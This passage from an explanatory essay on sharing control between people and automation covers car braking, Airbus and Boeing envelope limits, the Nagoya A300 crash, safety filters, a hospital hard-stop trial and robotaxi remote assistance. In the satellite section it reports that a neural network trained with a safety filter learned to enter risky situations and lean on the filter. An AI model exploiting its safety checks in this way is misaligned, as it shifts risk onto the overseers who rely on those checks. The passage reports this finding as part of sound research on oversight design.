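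Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that this exception matters a great deal in cars. In their main example, the vehicle in front brakes sharply and the distracted driver does nothing. The car can either warn her or brake by itself. If it brakes, it takes authority from her on its own initiative, which the principle of keeping the person in command forbids.

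They compare the two responses with a simple probability model. Let a be the probability that the computer recognizes the danger, b the probability that it recognizes that the driver isn't braking, and r the probability that she responds properly to a warning. If errors in a and b are independent, then

probability that a warning prevents the crash = a × b × r

probability that automatic braking prevents the crash = a × b

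Since r can't be more than 1, automatic braking always prevents at least as many of these crashes as a warning does. With invented values of 0.95 for a, 0.99 for b and 0.8 for r, a warning prevents 75% of them and automatic braking prevents 94%.

The drawback of automatic braking is that the computer can brake for a danger that isn't there. A false warning is annoying, but false emergency braking can cause the car behind to hit the driver's car. Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge this, but their formulas don't include how often drivers meet safe and dangerous situations, and those frequencies can reverse the result. Suppose the computer assesses a million situations in which the driver isn't braking, and only 100 of them are dangerous. Automatic braking prevents about 19 more crashes than warnings do. But if the computer mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one once in a thousand times,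 it brakes unnecessarily about 990 times. If more than about one in fifty of those false stops causes a crash, drivers would be safer with warnings.

A car's collision-warning system could make fewer mistakes by waiting for more information, but a late warning leaves the driver less time to respond. Automatic brakes need very little time, so the case for letting the machine act is strongest in the last moment or two before a possible collision, when it has the most information and the driver has little time left to react.

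Preventing a person from acting raises a different problem. In the paper's other example, a driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster vehicle coming up in the next lane. The car can warn her, stiffen the wheel so she has to push harder (a soft limit), or ignore her steering for a while (a hard limit). The hard limit prevents the most crashes because it works even if she persists. But if the computer is wrong and the lane is clear, the hard limit keeps her from changing lanes, while the soft limit lets her push through.

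Inagaki and two colleagues had earlier compared these kinds of support in a driving simulator. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking, but they didn't fully accept a car that blocked their lane changes, even though it prevented more accidents than warnings did. They weren't reacting to errors they had seen, because the simulated computer made none. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine act when they have failed to, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing something they want to do. They favour the stiffer wheel for lane changes because the driver can take back authority.

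They also connect authority with responsibility. If a person had almost no time to act, they write, it may not be wise to blame her for an accident just because she had all the authority. A designer who gives her the final say in the last half-second before a crash may expose her to blame without giving her much control over the outcome.

### Hard limits at Airbus and soft limits at Boeing

Airliner manufacturers have disagreed for decades about whether limits should be hard or soft. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers can therefore keep the aircraft within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads in which it flies safely. Engineers call this flight envelope protection. The Airbus A320 and the Boeing 777 show the two approaches:

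| | Airbus A320 | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|
| What the pilot holds | A small sidestick on a spring | A large column and wheel |
| Steep bank | Past 33°, she has to keep the stick over, and the aircraft rolls back to 33° if she lets go | Past about 35°, the wheel pushes back towards a shallower bank |
| If she insists | The bank stops at 67° | The bank increases |
| Pulling up near a stall | The computers hold the aircraft just short of the stall | The column becomes heavier, but she can still pull into a stall |
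| Pulling up hard at speed | The computers stop at 2.5 g, or two and a half times normal weight | No fixed limit |

On the Boeing, the pilot can tell how far she is past the normal range by how hard she has to push, while the Airbus stick feels much the same at the limit as anywhere else.

The case for Airbus's hard limits is clearest when a mountain appears ahead. The pilot can immediately pull the stick all the way back, and the computers will give her the steepest climb the wings can manage without stalling. A Boeing pilot has to find that limit by feel, while frightened, and may pull too little or too much.

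Boeing argues that a pilot may have a good reason to exceed the limit. Engineers design airliners to survive one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service, so a structure rated for 2.5 g should briefly withstand 3.75 g. A pilot would rather damage the aircraft than hit a mountain. The captain of China Airlines 006 reached about 5 g as he pulled out of his dive, which broke parts of the tail, but he landed safely.

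That accident supports Boeing's side less than it first seems. The captain levelled out with more than 9,000 feet to spare, so a gentler pull might have been enough. A hard limit on bank might also have kept the aircraft from rolling over, if it had worked with an engine out.

Hard limits also depend on sensors. When the data become unreliable, an Airbus drops some of its protections and gives the pilot more direct control. The same pull on the stick can then have a different result, so a pilot who is used to a hard limit has to notice when it is gone. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France 447 over the Atlantic, and the aircraft lost its protection against stalling. The pilot at the controls held the nose up, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

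### China Airlines 140

The designers of the Airbus and the Boeing had at least settled whether the pilot or the automation would prevail. But an older Airbus crashed at Nagoya, Japan, after a pilot and the autopilot had worked against each other through different control surfaces. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the official Japanese account, reconstructs the flight from its recorders.

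On 26 April 1994, an Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya from Taipei with 271 people on board. The first officer was flying by hand at about 1,070 feet when he accidentally triggered the go lever. This selected go-around mode, which makes the aircraft abandon its landing and climb. The engines sped up and the aircraft levelled off above its descent path. The captain noticed the mistake and told the first officer to disengage the mode, but it stayed on.

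Thirteen seconds after the mistake, the crew engaged both autopilots. The voice recording contains no clear explanation. Because go-around mode was still selected, the autopilots began commanding a climb. The captain had told the first officer to get back down to the descent path, so the first officer pushed the control column forward.

The column moved the elevators, the hinged flaps at the back of the stabilizer, to lower the nose. The autopilots responded by tilting the whole stabilizer to raise it. The first officer's pushing kept the aircraft from climbing, so the autopilots kept adding nose-up trim, somewhat like the heated tank's controller, which keeps opening the steam valve for as long as the liquid is too cold. In 18 seconds the stabilizer went from 5.3° to 12.3° nose-up, close to its limit.

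For a while, his push seemed to work. The aircraft descended almost to the correct path because the elevators and the stabilizer roughly cancelled each other out. But this used up nearly all of the elevators' travel, so he had little left to lower the nose further.

The autopilots were on for only about 30 seconds. Disengaging them did not reset the stabilizer, much as cutting out the trim left the Ethiopian 737 MAX trimmed nose-down. When the captain took over at about 510 feet, the elevators were already close to their nose-down limit.

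At about this time, an automatic protection called alpha floor increased the thrust because the wings were approaching a stall. The extra thrust, which would have helped on most flights, pushed the nose up because the engines hang below the wings. The stabilizer was also pushing it up. The captain then abandoned the landing and added more thrust. The NTSB (1994), writing to the FAA before the Japanese investigation had finished, reported that the nose reached 52° and the speed fell to 78 knots. The aircraft stalled at about 1,800 feet and hit the ground beside the runway, killing 264 people.

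### Why pushing didn't disengage the autopilot

Above 1,500 feet, pushing the column with about 33 pounds (15 kilograms) of force would have disengaged the A300's autopilot, but below that height, in landing or go-around mode, no amount of force would. The NTSB also found that in these modes the trim switches on the control wheel neither moved the stabilizer nor disengaged the autopilot. The aircraft made a distinctive sound when a pilot trimmed by hand, but no sound when the autopilot moved the stabilizer.

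One reason to make an autopilot harder to disengage near the ground is that a pilot who accidentally leans on the column during an automatic landing in fog shouldn't suddenly have to take over. The aircraft's manual also told pilots not to override the autopilot, and they could disengage it with a switch. Airbus could say that it had provided a clear choice between automatic and manual flight, and that the crew had mixed the two.

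The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission put much of the blame on the crew. Its twelve causes include the crew engaging the autopilots in the wrong mode and continuing to push, and the captain taking over late. They also include the lack of a direct warning about the stabilizer and the manufacturer's unclear descriptions in the manual. The Commission wrote that there is a limit to how well training can prepare a crew for functions they rarely use, because people think less well in an emergency. It therefore asked the French authorities and Airbus to review the design.

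I find it hard to see the push as a strange thing to do.

Pushing the control column usually lowers an aircraft's nose. In 1991, the crew of an Interflug Airbus A310 approaching Moscow resisted their autopilot without realizing it. The aircraft pitched up violently three times and nearly stalled each time before they regained control. The autopilot disengaged during the first climb, when the aircraft rose above 1,500 feet.

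In June 1993, ten months before the Nagoya accident, Airbus offered airlines a software change that would let a 33-pound push disengage the autopilot at any height above 400 feet. Airbus recommended the change but didn't require it, and China Airlines hadn't made it to the accident aircraft. The crew engaged the autopilots at about 1,040 feet, so the change would have applied. The NTSB thought the accident would probably not have happened if the autopilot had disconnected when the pilot pushed, or if something had alerted the crew that the stabilizer was moving. It noted that Boeing and Douglas autopilots disconnected in several ways at any height.

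### What the rules now require

In 2006 the FAA rewrote its autopilot standards in response to NTSB recommendations and applied them to newly certified aircraft, according to AIN's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006). EASA, the European regulator, proposed a corresponding rule. Under the current US rule, eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, the autopilot "may not create a potential hazard" when the crew apply an override force to the flight controls. Each pilot must also be able to disengage the autopilot quickly using a control on the wheel, and must get a visible and audible warning when it disengages.

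The rule doesn't specify that the autopilot has to switch off. FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), which advises manufacturers on how to comply, describes what should happen at different levels of force:

- If a pilot bumps the column while getting into her seat, the autopilot should stay on.
- If she pushes hard enough to show that she means to overpower it, it should disengage. On some aircraft, 25 pounds (11 kilograms) counts as enough outside the approach. The FAA has accepted higher forces for some approaches, landings and go-arounds, to avoid accidental disconnections.
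- If she keeps pushing with less force than that, the autopilot may stay on, but this mustn't become hazardous. The FAA's example is that the trim should not run against her.

The last of these addresses what happened at Nagoya. A manufacturer may also build an autopilot that doesn't disengage when the pilot applies force to the controls, provided that overriding it isn't hazardous, even if the pilot suddenly lets go.

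The aircraft may lurch when the autopilot disengages under force. ALPA Japan's *The misconceptions of the accident investigation by Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission* (2014) disputes the official account of another accident. The Commission had concluded that the captain pulled on the control wheel to stop the aircraft from gaining speed, which disrupted the autopilot and made the nose rise sharply. Under the US rule, disengaging the autopilot in normal conditions must cause no more than a minor disturbance to the flight path.

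### A filter that changes as little as possible

Engineers can also build a limit into the path between the person and the machine. A minimal-change safety filter checks each command before the machine carries it out. If the command is safe, the filter passes it on unchanged. If it isn't, the filter substitutes the safe command that is nearest to it. In symbols, where uh is the person's command, the filter chooses the u that makes

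(u − uh)²

as small as possible, out of all the commands that keep the system safe.

Suppose a person is driving a remote-controlled vehicle towards a wall, and its speed in metres per second may not exceed half the remaining distance in metres. With 20 m left, the cap is 10 m/s. If she asks for 14 m/s, the vehicle does 10, the nearest safe speed. If she asks for 6, it does 6. A system that blended her command with its own would usually change the 6 as well, even though that speed was already safe.

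The cap falls as the vehicle approaches the wall, to 5 m/s at 10 m and 2 m/s at 4 m. A vehicle that stays exactly at the cap halves its distance from the wall about every 1.4 seconds and never hits it. It must first slow down at 5 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road and impossible on ice, so the formula is safe only if the designer has judged the brakes and the road surface correctly.

It also depends on the distance sensor. Suppose the vehicle really is 20 m from the wall:

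| Sensor reading | Cap | She asks for 14 m/s | She asks for 6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m (correct) | 10 m/s | 10 m/s | 6 m/s |
| 40 m | 20 m/s | 14 m/s | 6 m/s |
| 8 m | 4 m/s | 4 m/s | 4 m/s |

If the sensor is stuck at 40 m, the filter lets her drive at 14 m/s, and she reaches the wall in 1.4 seconds. She could still slow down herself, but she may not if she has come to rely on the filter. If the sensor is stuck at 8 m, the vehicle can't go faster than 4 m/s, even if she can see that the way is clear and something is about to hit her from behind. If the sensor is stuck at zero, the vehicle won't move.

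A designer who knows that the sensor can be wrong by up to 2 m can subtract 2 m from every reading. The speed cap at a reading of 20 m then falls to 9 m/s. This makes the system somewhat slower but protects against small errors. It doesn't help if the sensor has failed completely.

In November 2014, two of the three sensors that measure the wings' angle to the oncoming air froze in position on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 climbing out of Bilbao. The computers wrongly calculated that the aircraft was close to a stall and lowered the nose. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots stopped the descent by pulling back on the stick. They had to keep pulling until they disabled the stall protection by switching off one of the units that supplied the computers with air data. Being able to turn the protection off made it safer, although finding out how took some time and knowledge.

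### Limits that the operator can change

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a US Air Force Research Laboratory project that gave operators a more convenient way to change a filter's limits. In its hypothetical mission, one or more satellites fly around another to inspect it. A neural network, trained in simulation with rewards for good results, proposes each movement, and a minimal-change filter checks the movement against a set of constraints. One constraint is a speed limit that falls as the satellite gets closer to its target. Others keep the satellite from pointing sensitive instruments at the Sun or running down its battery.

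Operators can drag the constraints into a different order of priority, change their values or switch them off one at a time. Ranking matters because a satellite may not be able to point its solar panels at the Sun and its antenna at a ground station at the same time. An operator expecting an important message could put communication first for ten minutes, then move the battery back to the top. The rest of the filter would keep working.

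This combines two of the rules for settling conflicts. The filter prevails over the neural network from moment to moment, but the operator prevails over the filter because she sets the limits. She can also override the network's control with scripted commands.

The neural network itself gave operators much less to adjust. The team had hoped to let them change the weight of each goal, such as saving fuel or finishing quickly, during a mission, but the method wasn't mature enough to include in the interface. Instead, an operator can choose between networks that the team trained beforehand with different priorities, but she has few ways to direct the one she chooses.

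The difference makes sense given how the two parts work. A speed limit in the filter is a number in a formula, so changing the number changes the limit. A trained network has no single number that sets how much priority it gives to saving fuel. Its priorities come from the rewards used in training and are spread across all its connections, so a designer who wants adjustable priorities has to train the network for that from the start.

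Hobbs and colleagues also found that a network trained with the filter could become dependent on it. Unless training penalized the network each time the filter intervened, the network entered risky situations and relied on the filter to handle them. People might do something similar with a hard limit they trust.

The project shows that engineers can build this kind of control. The team connected the interface to drones standing in for satellites, and changes to the constraints took effect in real time. But the team left studies with operators for later, so nobody yet knows whether operators would choose good constraints under pressure, or switch one off and forget about it.

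### A near-hard stop on a prescription

A randomized trial in two Philadelphia hospitals, published by Brian Strom and colleagues in 2010, measured both the benefits and the harms of a strict limit. Taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole can cause dangerous bleeding. Hospital computers already warned doctors about such combinations, but doctors often overrode the warnings. The trial tested an alert that was nearly a hard stop because it blocked the order. A doctor who still wanted the drug had to take extra steps outside the ordering screen, usually a call to the pharmacy.

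According to Penn Medicine, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to either the new alert, a near-hard stop, or the hospitals' existing procedure, which relied on pharmacists. The two groups' orders set off 342 alerts. The researchers wanted clinicians not to order the drug again within ten minutes of an alert. Clinicians did as intended after 57.2% of alerts in the near-hard stop group and 13.5% in the other group.

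After six months, the university's ethics review board stopped the trial because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients. Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* describes them as rare cases that could have benefited from getting the risky combination immediately. Strom said the alert "worked extremely well, but putting it in place actually hurt people".

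Four patients is a lot for a trial with only 342 alerts across both groups. But the trial mainly measured what doctors ordered, so the figures don't show how many patients the alert saved from bleeding. It may have prevented more harm than it caused. The delays were easier to see because doctors can identify a patient who waited for a drug, but not one who would have bled without the alert.

A later review found four studies comparing hard stops with soft ones, and hard stops did better in three of them, so making every limit soft doesn't solve the problem. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom advised using hard alerts only for orders that must be stopped, such as isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, for a pregnant woman. By that standard, the rescue drone's battery limit should be soft, because a colleague upstream with a spare battery would be a good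 reason to fly on.

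## Costs of partial control and the case for all-or-nothing automation

A soft limit on the rescue drone's battery helps only if the coordinator is paying attention when the warning appears. Some researchers and companies argue that people supervise machines too poorly for designers to rely on this, and that designers should instead assign each function entirely to the machine or entirely to a person.

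### The case for removing the supervisor

People are bad at watching for rare events, and good automation rarely fails. The National Academies cite the engineer Mica Endsley, who uses the term "automation conundrum" to mean that the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its supervisor is to have the information she needs and be able to take over. Graded control doesn't obviously help, because a driver can't nudge a car away from a danger she hasn't seen.

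A supervisor can also make things worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car's automation makes 10 errors in a million kilometres that would each cause a crash. The driver catches 4 of them but causes 3 crashes by grabbing the wheel when the car was right, so her supervision reduces the total slightly, from 10 crashes to 9. Now the manufacturer cuts the errors to 1. If she is as watchful as before and makes as many mistakes of her own, she prevents 0.4 crashes and causes 3, for a total of 3.6 crashes instead of the 1 that would happen without her. She would probably intervene less often as the car improved, but she would still have fewer crashes to prevent.

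*To automate or not to automate* (2023), a human factors paper that Mark Young of the University of Southampton co-wrote, argues that a person should keep a job until the machine can do all of it, with no stage of partial automation in between. It calls this the "cliff-edge" principle. In *Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (2016), Lu, Happee and colleagues describe a related idea from Frank Flemisch and others, an "uncanny valley" in which intermediate automation may be more hazardous than either very little or a great deal.

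Google's self-driving car project reached a similar conclusion after a 2012 trial with its own employees. The company described the trial in a monthly report in October 2015 to explain why it had chosen full automation (Fortune, 2015). The employees commuted in the car and had to be ready to take over at any moment. They had promised in writing to pay attention and knew that cameras were recording them (Waymo, 2016). They found their commutes less tiring, and one woman suddenly had the energy to exercise and cook dinner.

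While his car was travelling at 65 miles per hour, one man turned round to search the back seat for his laptop because he wanted to charge his phone. "People trust technology very quickly once they see it works," Google wrote in a report quoted by Inverse. Google added that "it's difficult for them to dip in and out of the task of driving" when the car encourages them to relax. Its next prototype had no steering wheel or pedals.

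This is an anecdote from Google, which had a product to promote, and it omits how many drivers misbehaved and for how long. Still, these drivers had signed a promise and were on camera, so ordinary owners seem unlikely to do better.

Donald Norman, a design researcher, has warned about the same stage of automation for decades. In a passage quoted in Experientia's *Don Norman on why “mostly autonomous” cars are dangerous*, he divides the shift from manual to fully autonomous driving into four stages, A to D. He fears stage C, which is "mostly-but-not-quite-fully-automated". Norman (2016) adds that partial automation gives drivers a false sense of security.

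In *The Human Side of Automation*, Norman calls full automation good but says that reaching it requires passing through dangerous stages of partial automation. In the meantime, he wants designers to treat the driver and the automation as collaborating partners. He had recommended something similar much earlier, in *The “problem” of automation* (Norman, 1990), where he blamed poor feedback rather than too much automation and called for "a soft, compliant technology, not a rigid, formal one". Norman thus shares the all-or-nothing camp's view that partial automation is dangerous, but he agrees with Woods and Sarter about how to design for it.

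### What robotaxis kept

Google's project became Waymo, which by early 2026 was carrying paying passengers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and several other American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Baidu runs a similar service in China. Passengers don't have to watch the road, so these cars are about as close to the all-or-nothing ideal as any vehicles on public roads.

Yet people still direct these cars. A passenger can change the destination or ask the car to pull over, and a remote worker can help when the software can't resolve a situation. If a removal van is blocking a narrow street, for example, the car stops and sends its camera pictures to a remote worker, who tells it that the lane is closed or draws a path around the van. In 2024 Waymo said its staff gave this kind of help while the software continued to steer and brake. In February 2026 its chief safety officer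 told a US Senate committee that remote staff guide the cars and don't drive them.

So the company that gave up on partial automation has kept graded control. It no longer relies on a person to notice that something is wrong, because the car sends a request. This avoids the problem illustrated by the man with the laptop, but only when the software can detect that it needs help.

Help from remote workers can also be wrong or late. In January 2024 a remote worker in San Francisco missed a red light and sent a Waymo car through it, and a moped rider who braked for the car fell off. When a power cut in December 2025 disabled the city's traffic lights, Waymo's cars could treat each junction as a four-way stop, but some still sent staff a request for confirmation first. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

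If each of 1,000 cars needs 30 seconds of help once an hour, about 8 people can handle the requests. If a blackout makes every car need 30 seconds of help once every five minutes, the fleet needs 100 people.

Remote staff may also intervene when they needn't. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, had 24 people monitor between three and nine simulated cars at a time and call another operator when one was stuck. The longer a car stood still, the more likely they were to call for help, whether or not it needed any (correlation 0.83). More than half of the unnecessary calls were for cars picking up or dropping off passengers. Without the amber alert that normally appeared after ten seconds, participants called more often, for both stuck cars and cars that weren't stuck.

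The messages on the screen mattered more than the waiting. Participants sent help 92% of the time when a car requested it, and left the car alone 94% of the time when it didn't. These were 15-minute role-playing trials, so they can't show how attentive a remote worker is towards the end of a shift. They do suggest that a supervisor who has been told little about a pause tends to intervene.

### When the same input does different things

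Partial control also gives people more to learn and keep track of, because each mode can give an existing control a new meaning. A cruise control with four buttons and one mode has four functions for the driver to learn. With three modes it can have twelve, and the driver must also know which mode is active each time she presses a button.

The usual explanation for the crash of Air Inter 148 near Strasbourg in January 1992 is a mode error of this kind. Pilots of the Airbus A320 set the descent with one knob, and the number they dialled meant an angle in one mode and a vertical speed in another. The crew probably wanted a descent of 3.3 degrees, which at 150 knots loses about 880 feet a minute. If they dialled the number in vertical speed mode, the display showed "-33" instead of "-3.3", and the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet a minute, nearly four times as fast. It hit a mountain in the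 dark, killing 87 of the 96 people on board, although neither the knob nor the automation had malfunctioned.

Automation can also change modes without anyone selecting a new one, which Woods and Sarter call an indirect mode change. Its internal logic, sensor readings or an input the pilot made for another reason can trigger the change.

In July 2013 the crew of Asiana 214, a Boeing 777, were too high on their approach to San Francisco. The changes happened in this order:

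1. The pilot selected a mode for changing height. The altitude set on the panel was above the aircraft, so the automation began to climb.
2. He wanted to descend, so he disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
3. Moving the levers by hand in that mode put the automatic throttle into a setting called "hold", in which it no longer controlled the speed.
4. The crew expected it to keep the aircraft at its approach speed. Instead the aircraft slowed to more than 30 knots below that speed and struck the sea wall before the runway.

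Three of the 307 people on board died. The pilot had asked for less thrust, which also changed the mode to "hold", though he had never asked for that.

Sarter and Woods had found the misunderstandings behind such accidents in simulators long before. In a 1994 study, they gave 20 airline pilots a series of tasks on a simulated Boeing 737. The pilots handled standard tasks well, but many had gaps in their understanding of the automation that showed up mainly in unusual situations with little time. In their 1998 report, Woods and Sarter wrote that they could observe these problems directly in full simulated flights. The same problems occurred occasionally in airline service, usually without consequences, and few led to near misses or accidents. They attributed the low number of serious cases largely to pilots' expertise. Airlines and instructors had worked out policies, tricks and warnings to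 get round the awkward parts of the automation, and some told crews not to use certain features.

Mode errors are a good argument against adding modes, but they also happen with on/off control, because "on" and "off" are modes too. The older drivers in the Stanford simulator who turned a disconnected wheel had confused the two. Graded control also doesn't always need more modes. A push on a springy steering wheel always moves the car in the direction of the push, and an accelerator that overrides cruise control always makes the car go faster. Mode errors are mainly a problem for controls whose effect depends on a setting that the person may have forgotten or that changed while she was busy.

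### What happens as automation does more

A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues is the most widely cited evidence that more automation makes people worse at dealing with its failures. It combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. A system had a higher degree of automation if it did more of the same step or took on a later one, in the sequence of gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

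Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the researchers used rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and by each result, then measured how well the two rankings matched. A score of 1 means that the result rose with every step in automation, -1 that it fell with every step, and 0 that there was no relationship. Averaged across the experiments, the scores were:

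| Result | Number of experiments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | -0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | -0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | -0.29 |

With more automation, routine work went better and took somewhat less effort, but people were less aware of what was happening and performed worse after a breakdown. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They found no degree of automation low enough to give people the benefits without any of the drawbacks, so they doubted the common advice that a medium degree is best.

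The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses an action. The scores were 0.68 for routine performance and -0.90 for performance after a breakdown. However, the second score appears to come from only two of the six experiments, since the others didn't measure what happened when people had to do the work by hand. The scores also reflect only whether a difference was statistically significant, so a huge drop counts the same as a small one. Awareness fell with more automation in five of the 11 experiments, showed no effect in four and rose in two.

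Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control rooms, doubt that these results apply to professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that nearly all the experiments used students doing laboratory tasks. The few with pilots, air traffic controllers or military personnel showed no consistent pattern. One with air traffic controllers found that automation had no effect on anything it measured. Another, with airline pilots, found a clear benefit in routine work but didn't test what happens when the automation breaks down.

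In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) analysed an experiment in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, where licensed crews followed realistic procedures with different amounts of computer support. They report that the crews' awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. They found neither the expected fall in workload nor a worse response to failures.

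Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who wrote the meta-analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that this was not a fair test because the automation never failed. A valve in the plant didn't close, but the computer support kept working. One would expect better support to help a crew with a broken valve, or at least not to hurt. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the support itself disappears or gives wrong advice.

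Their other criticisms are also fairly damaging. The awareness test asked operators how important each measurement was at a given moment, which a well-trained operator might know without having noticed whether the valve was open. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. And as automation increased, the crews reported feeling more out of touch, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

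Jamieson and Skraaning are right that evidence from students shouldn't settle the design of a nuclear control room. Wickens and colleagues are also right that an experiment without an automation failure can't show how crews handle one. They themselves call the question open for complex workplaces.

Later reviews haven't settled the question. In 2022 the National Academies accepted the lumberjack effect and concluded that intermediate levels of automation keep people better informed than full automation does, but generally not well enough to overcome the problem. Vasta and Biondi (2025) undertook a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because earlier studies of cars conflicted. Some found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

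Several airlines defined fixed levels of automation for their pilots and then dropped them, according to a 2013 report for the FAA cited by Jamieson and Skraaning. A single scale was awkward because pilots could switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight computer on and off in many combinations, which didn't run in order from less automation to more.

### Noticing an error and being able to correct it

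The argument for all-or-nothing automation often fails to separate the claim that people stop paying attention when a machine does most of a job from the claim that they shouldn't have partial means of correcting the machine. The first claim could be true even if the second is false.

Let n be the probability that a person notices an error in time, and let a be the probability that she corrects it successfully once she has noticed. Then

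probability that she catches the error = n × a

Inattention lowers n, the share of errors a person notices, while directability is meant to raise a, the share of noticed errors that person corrects. Suppose a driver whose only option is to take over notices half of the car's errors and corrects 60% of those. She corrects 30% of all errors. If finer controls raise a to 90%, she corrects 45%, even though she is no more attentive. The improvement disappears only if the finer controls make her so complacent that n falls to a third or less.

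Google's trial and the meta-analysis are mostly about how much of the work is automated. The meta-analysis chose experiments that varied this amount, and it didn't compare different ways of correcting the same automation. It measured performance after a breakdown using cases where the automation stopped completely and people had to do everything by hand. These were full takeovers, so the poor results are evidence against relying on an off switch at least as much as against partial automation.

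The evidence about *a* comes from people who had already noticed a problem, such as the test-track drivers who pushed their car away from a parked one, the Nottingham coordinators who corrected an assignment in seconds, and the Ethiopian Airlines crew, who had no usable way to correct the trim. These cases do not show that people stay alert for hours. In the Delft simulator study of failures without warning, drivers had to notice the error and then steer, so the study bears on both probabilities. Its results favoured shared control.

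An advocate of all-or-nothing automation can accept all this and still argue that n is too low for a to matter. That is right for a driver on a motorway who is looking for her laptop. It is less convincing for a pilot who has just been assigned a new runway, or a coordinator whose colleague has found a rucksack, because they already know that the plan needs to change and didn't learn it by watching the machine for mistakes.

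### Whether easy correction keeps people alert

If finer controls also changed how closely people watch the automation, the two claims would be harder to separate. Easy-to-use controls might keep a person involved, but they might also lead her to watch less closely by reassuring her that she can always correct problems later.

Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, found some support for the hopeful view. Twelve pilots in a flight simulator had to follow a path, watch a set of lights and gauges, and attack targets on the ground. They always did the first two tasks by hand. The computer sometimes handled the whole attack, and sometimes only found and identified the target, leaving the pilot to check the choice and release the weapon.

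Pilots responded faster to changes in the lights and gauges when they had to release the weapon themselves than when the computer handled the whole attack, even though full automation left them less to do. Hancock had suggested before the experiment that being responsible for an action one can't control is stressful, and that watching the computer fire might be more demanding than firing. The experiment was small, with six-minute automated trials and six targets in each, and the pilots' flying experience ranged from under 100 hours to 5,500.

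More importantly, Hancock's pilots had to act. Consistent with this, the meta-analysis recommended keeping people at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever they may have to take over. An optional control doesn't require that involvement. For example, a driver with a well-designed gap switch can set it once and not think about it again for an hour.

Even a compulsory step can become routine, as it did for the Nottingham coordinators who approved plans without discussing them. Simulator studies also provide some evidence that drivers rely on the automation. Drivers in one simulator went faster when the wheel guided them, and some people in the Stanford simulator closed their eyes when the car drove perfectly. The best evidence to the contrary comes from the IIHS survey. Owners whose systems stayed on when they steered were less likely to say they would take their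 hands off the wheel, though drivers can keep their hands on the wheel without paying attention.

People's attention probably depends mostly on how much the job requires their involvement and how often the automation makes visible mistakes, and only a little on how easy the automation is to correct. A proper test would give people the same automation with different means of correction and watch them for hours rather than minutes. Without such a test, designers have little basis for relying on better controls to keep people attentive.

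### Whose action it was

Opponents of partial control also worry about blame. If a driver and a machine are both turning the wheel when the car hits somebody, it may be hard to say which of them caused it. Under all-or-nothing control, only one of them is driving at any time.

That answer doesn't always settle who is responsible. In March 2018 an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The safety driver could have taken over at any time, but she had been looking down, and investigators found that her phone had been streaming a television programme. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Nobody disputed that the automation had been steering, but people disagreed about how much blame belonged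 to Uber for asking one person to spend hours watching a car that seldom needed her.

Lu and colleagues draw on Flemisch's work to say that ability makes control possible, control brings responsibility, and responsibility gives a person reason to exercise control. The Uber driver had the responsibility and a way to take control, but the job made it unlikely that she would be ready to use it. Hancock similarly objects to turning people into passive monitors while society still holds them responsible for the result.

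Shared control can cause a crash that neither the driver nor the automation steered towards. If the driver steers left around a fallen branch and the automation steers right, the blended command can send the car into the branch. The computer can record both commands and the weight it gave each, so investigators could work out exactly what the driver and the machine contributed, but the record would show both steering around the branch.

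Giving the person clear final authority avoids this. For example, any push above a stated force could override the automation, as on autopilots that disengage when a pilot pushes hard enough. The car would then go left around the branch, and it would be fair to hold the driver responsible for going left, but only if she knew the rule and had the strength and time to push that hard. As Inagaki and Sheridan warned, she would not have time in the last half-second before a crash.

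Waymo's software, by contrast, is supposed to treat a remote worker's guidance as advice and keep final control of the driving, which suggests that the company should be responsible for what the car does. But in January 2024 a Waymo car ran a red light by following a worker's mistaken instruction, so the worker's guidance evidently carried more authority than that description implies.

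## Steering AI agents while they work

Waymo's remote workers guide software that does the driving. People guide AI agents in a similar way, but the agents may be writing a program, searching the web or sorting email. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task through a series of actions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, uses much the same definition.

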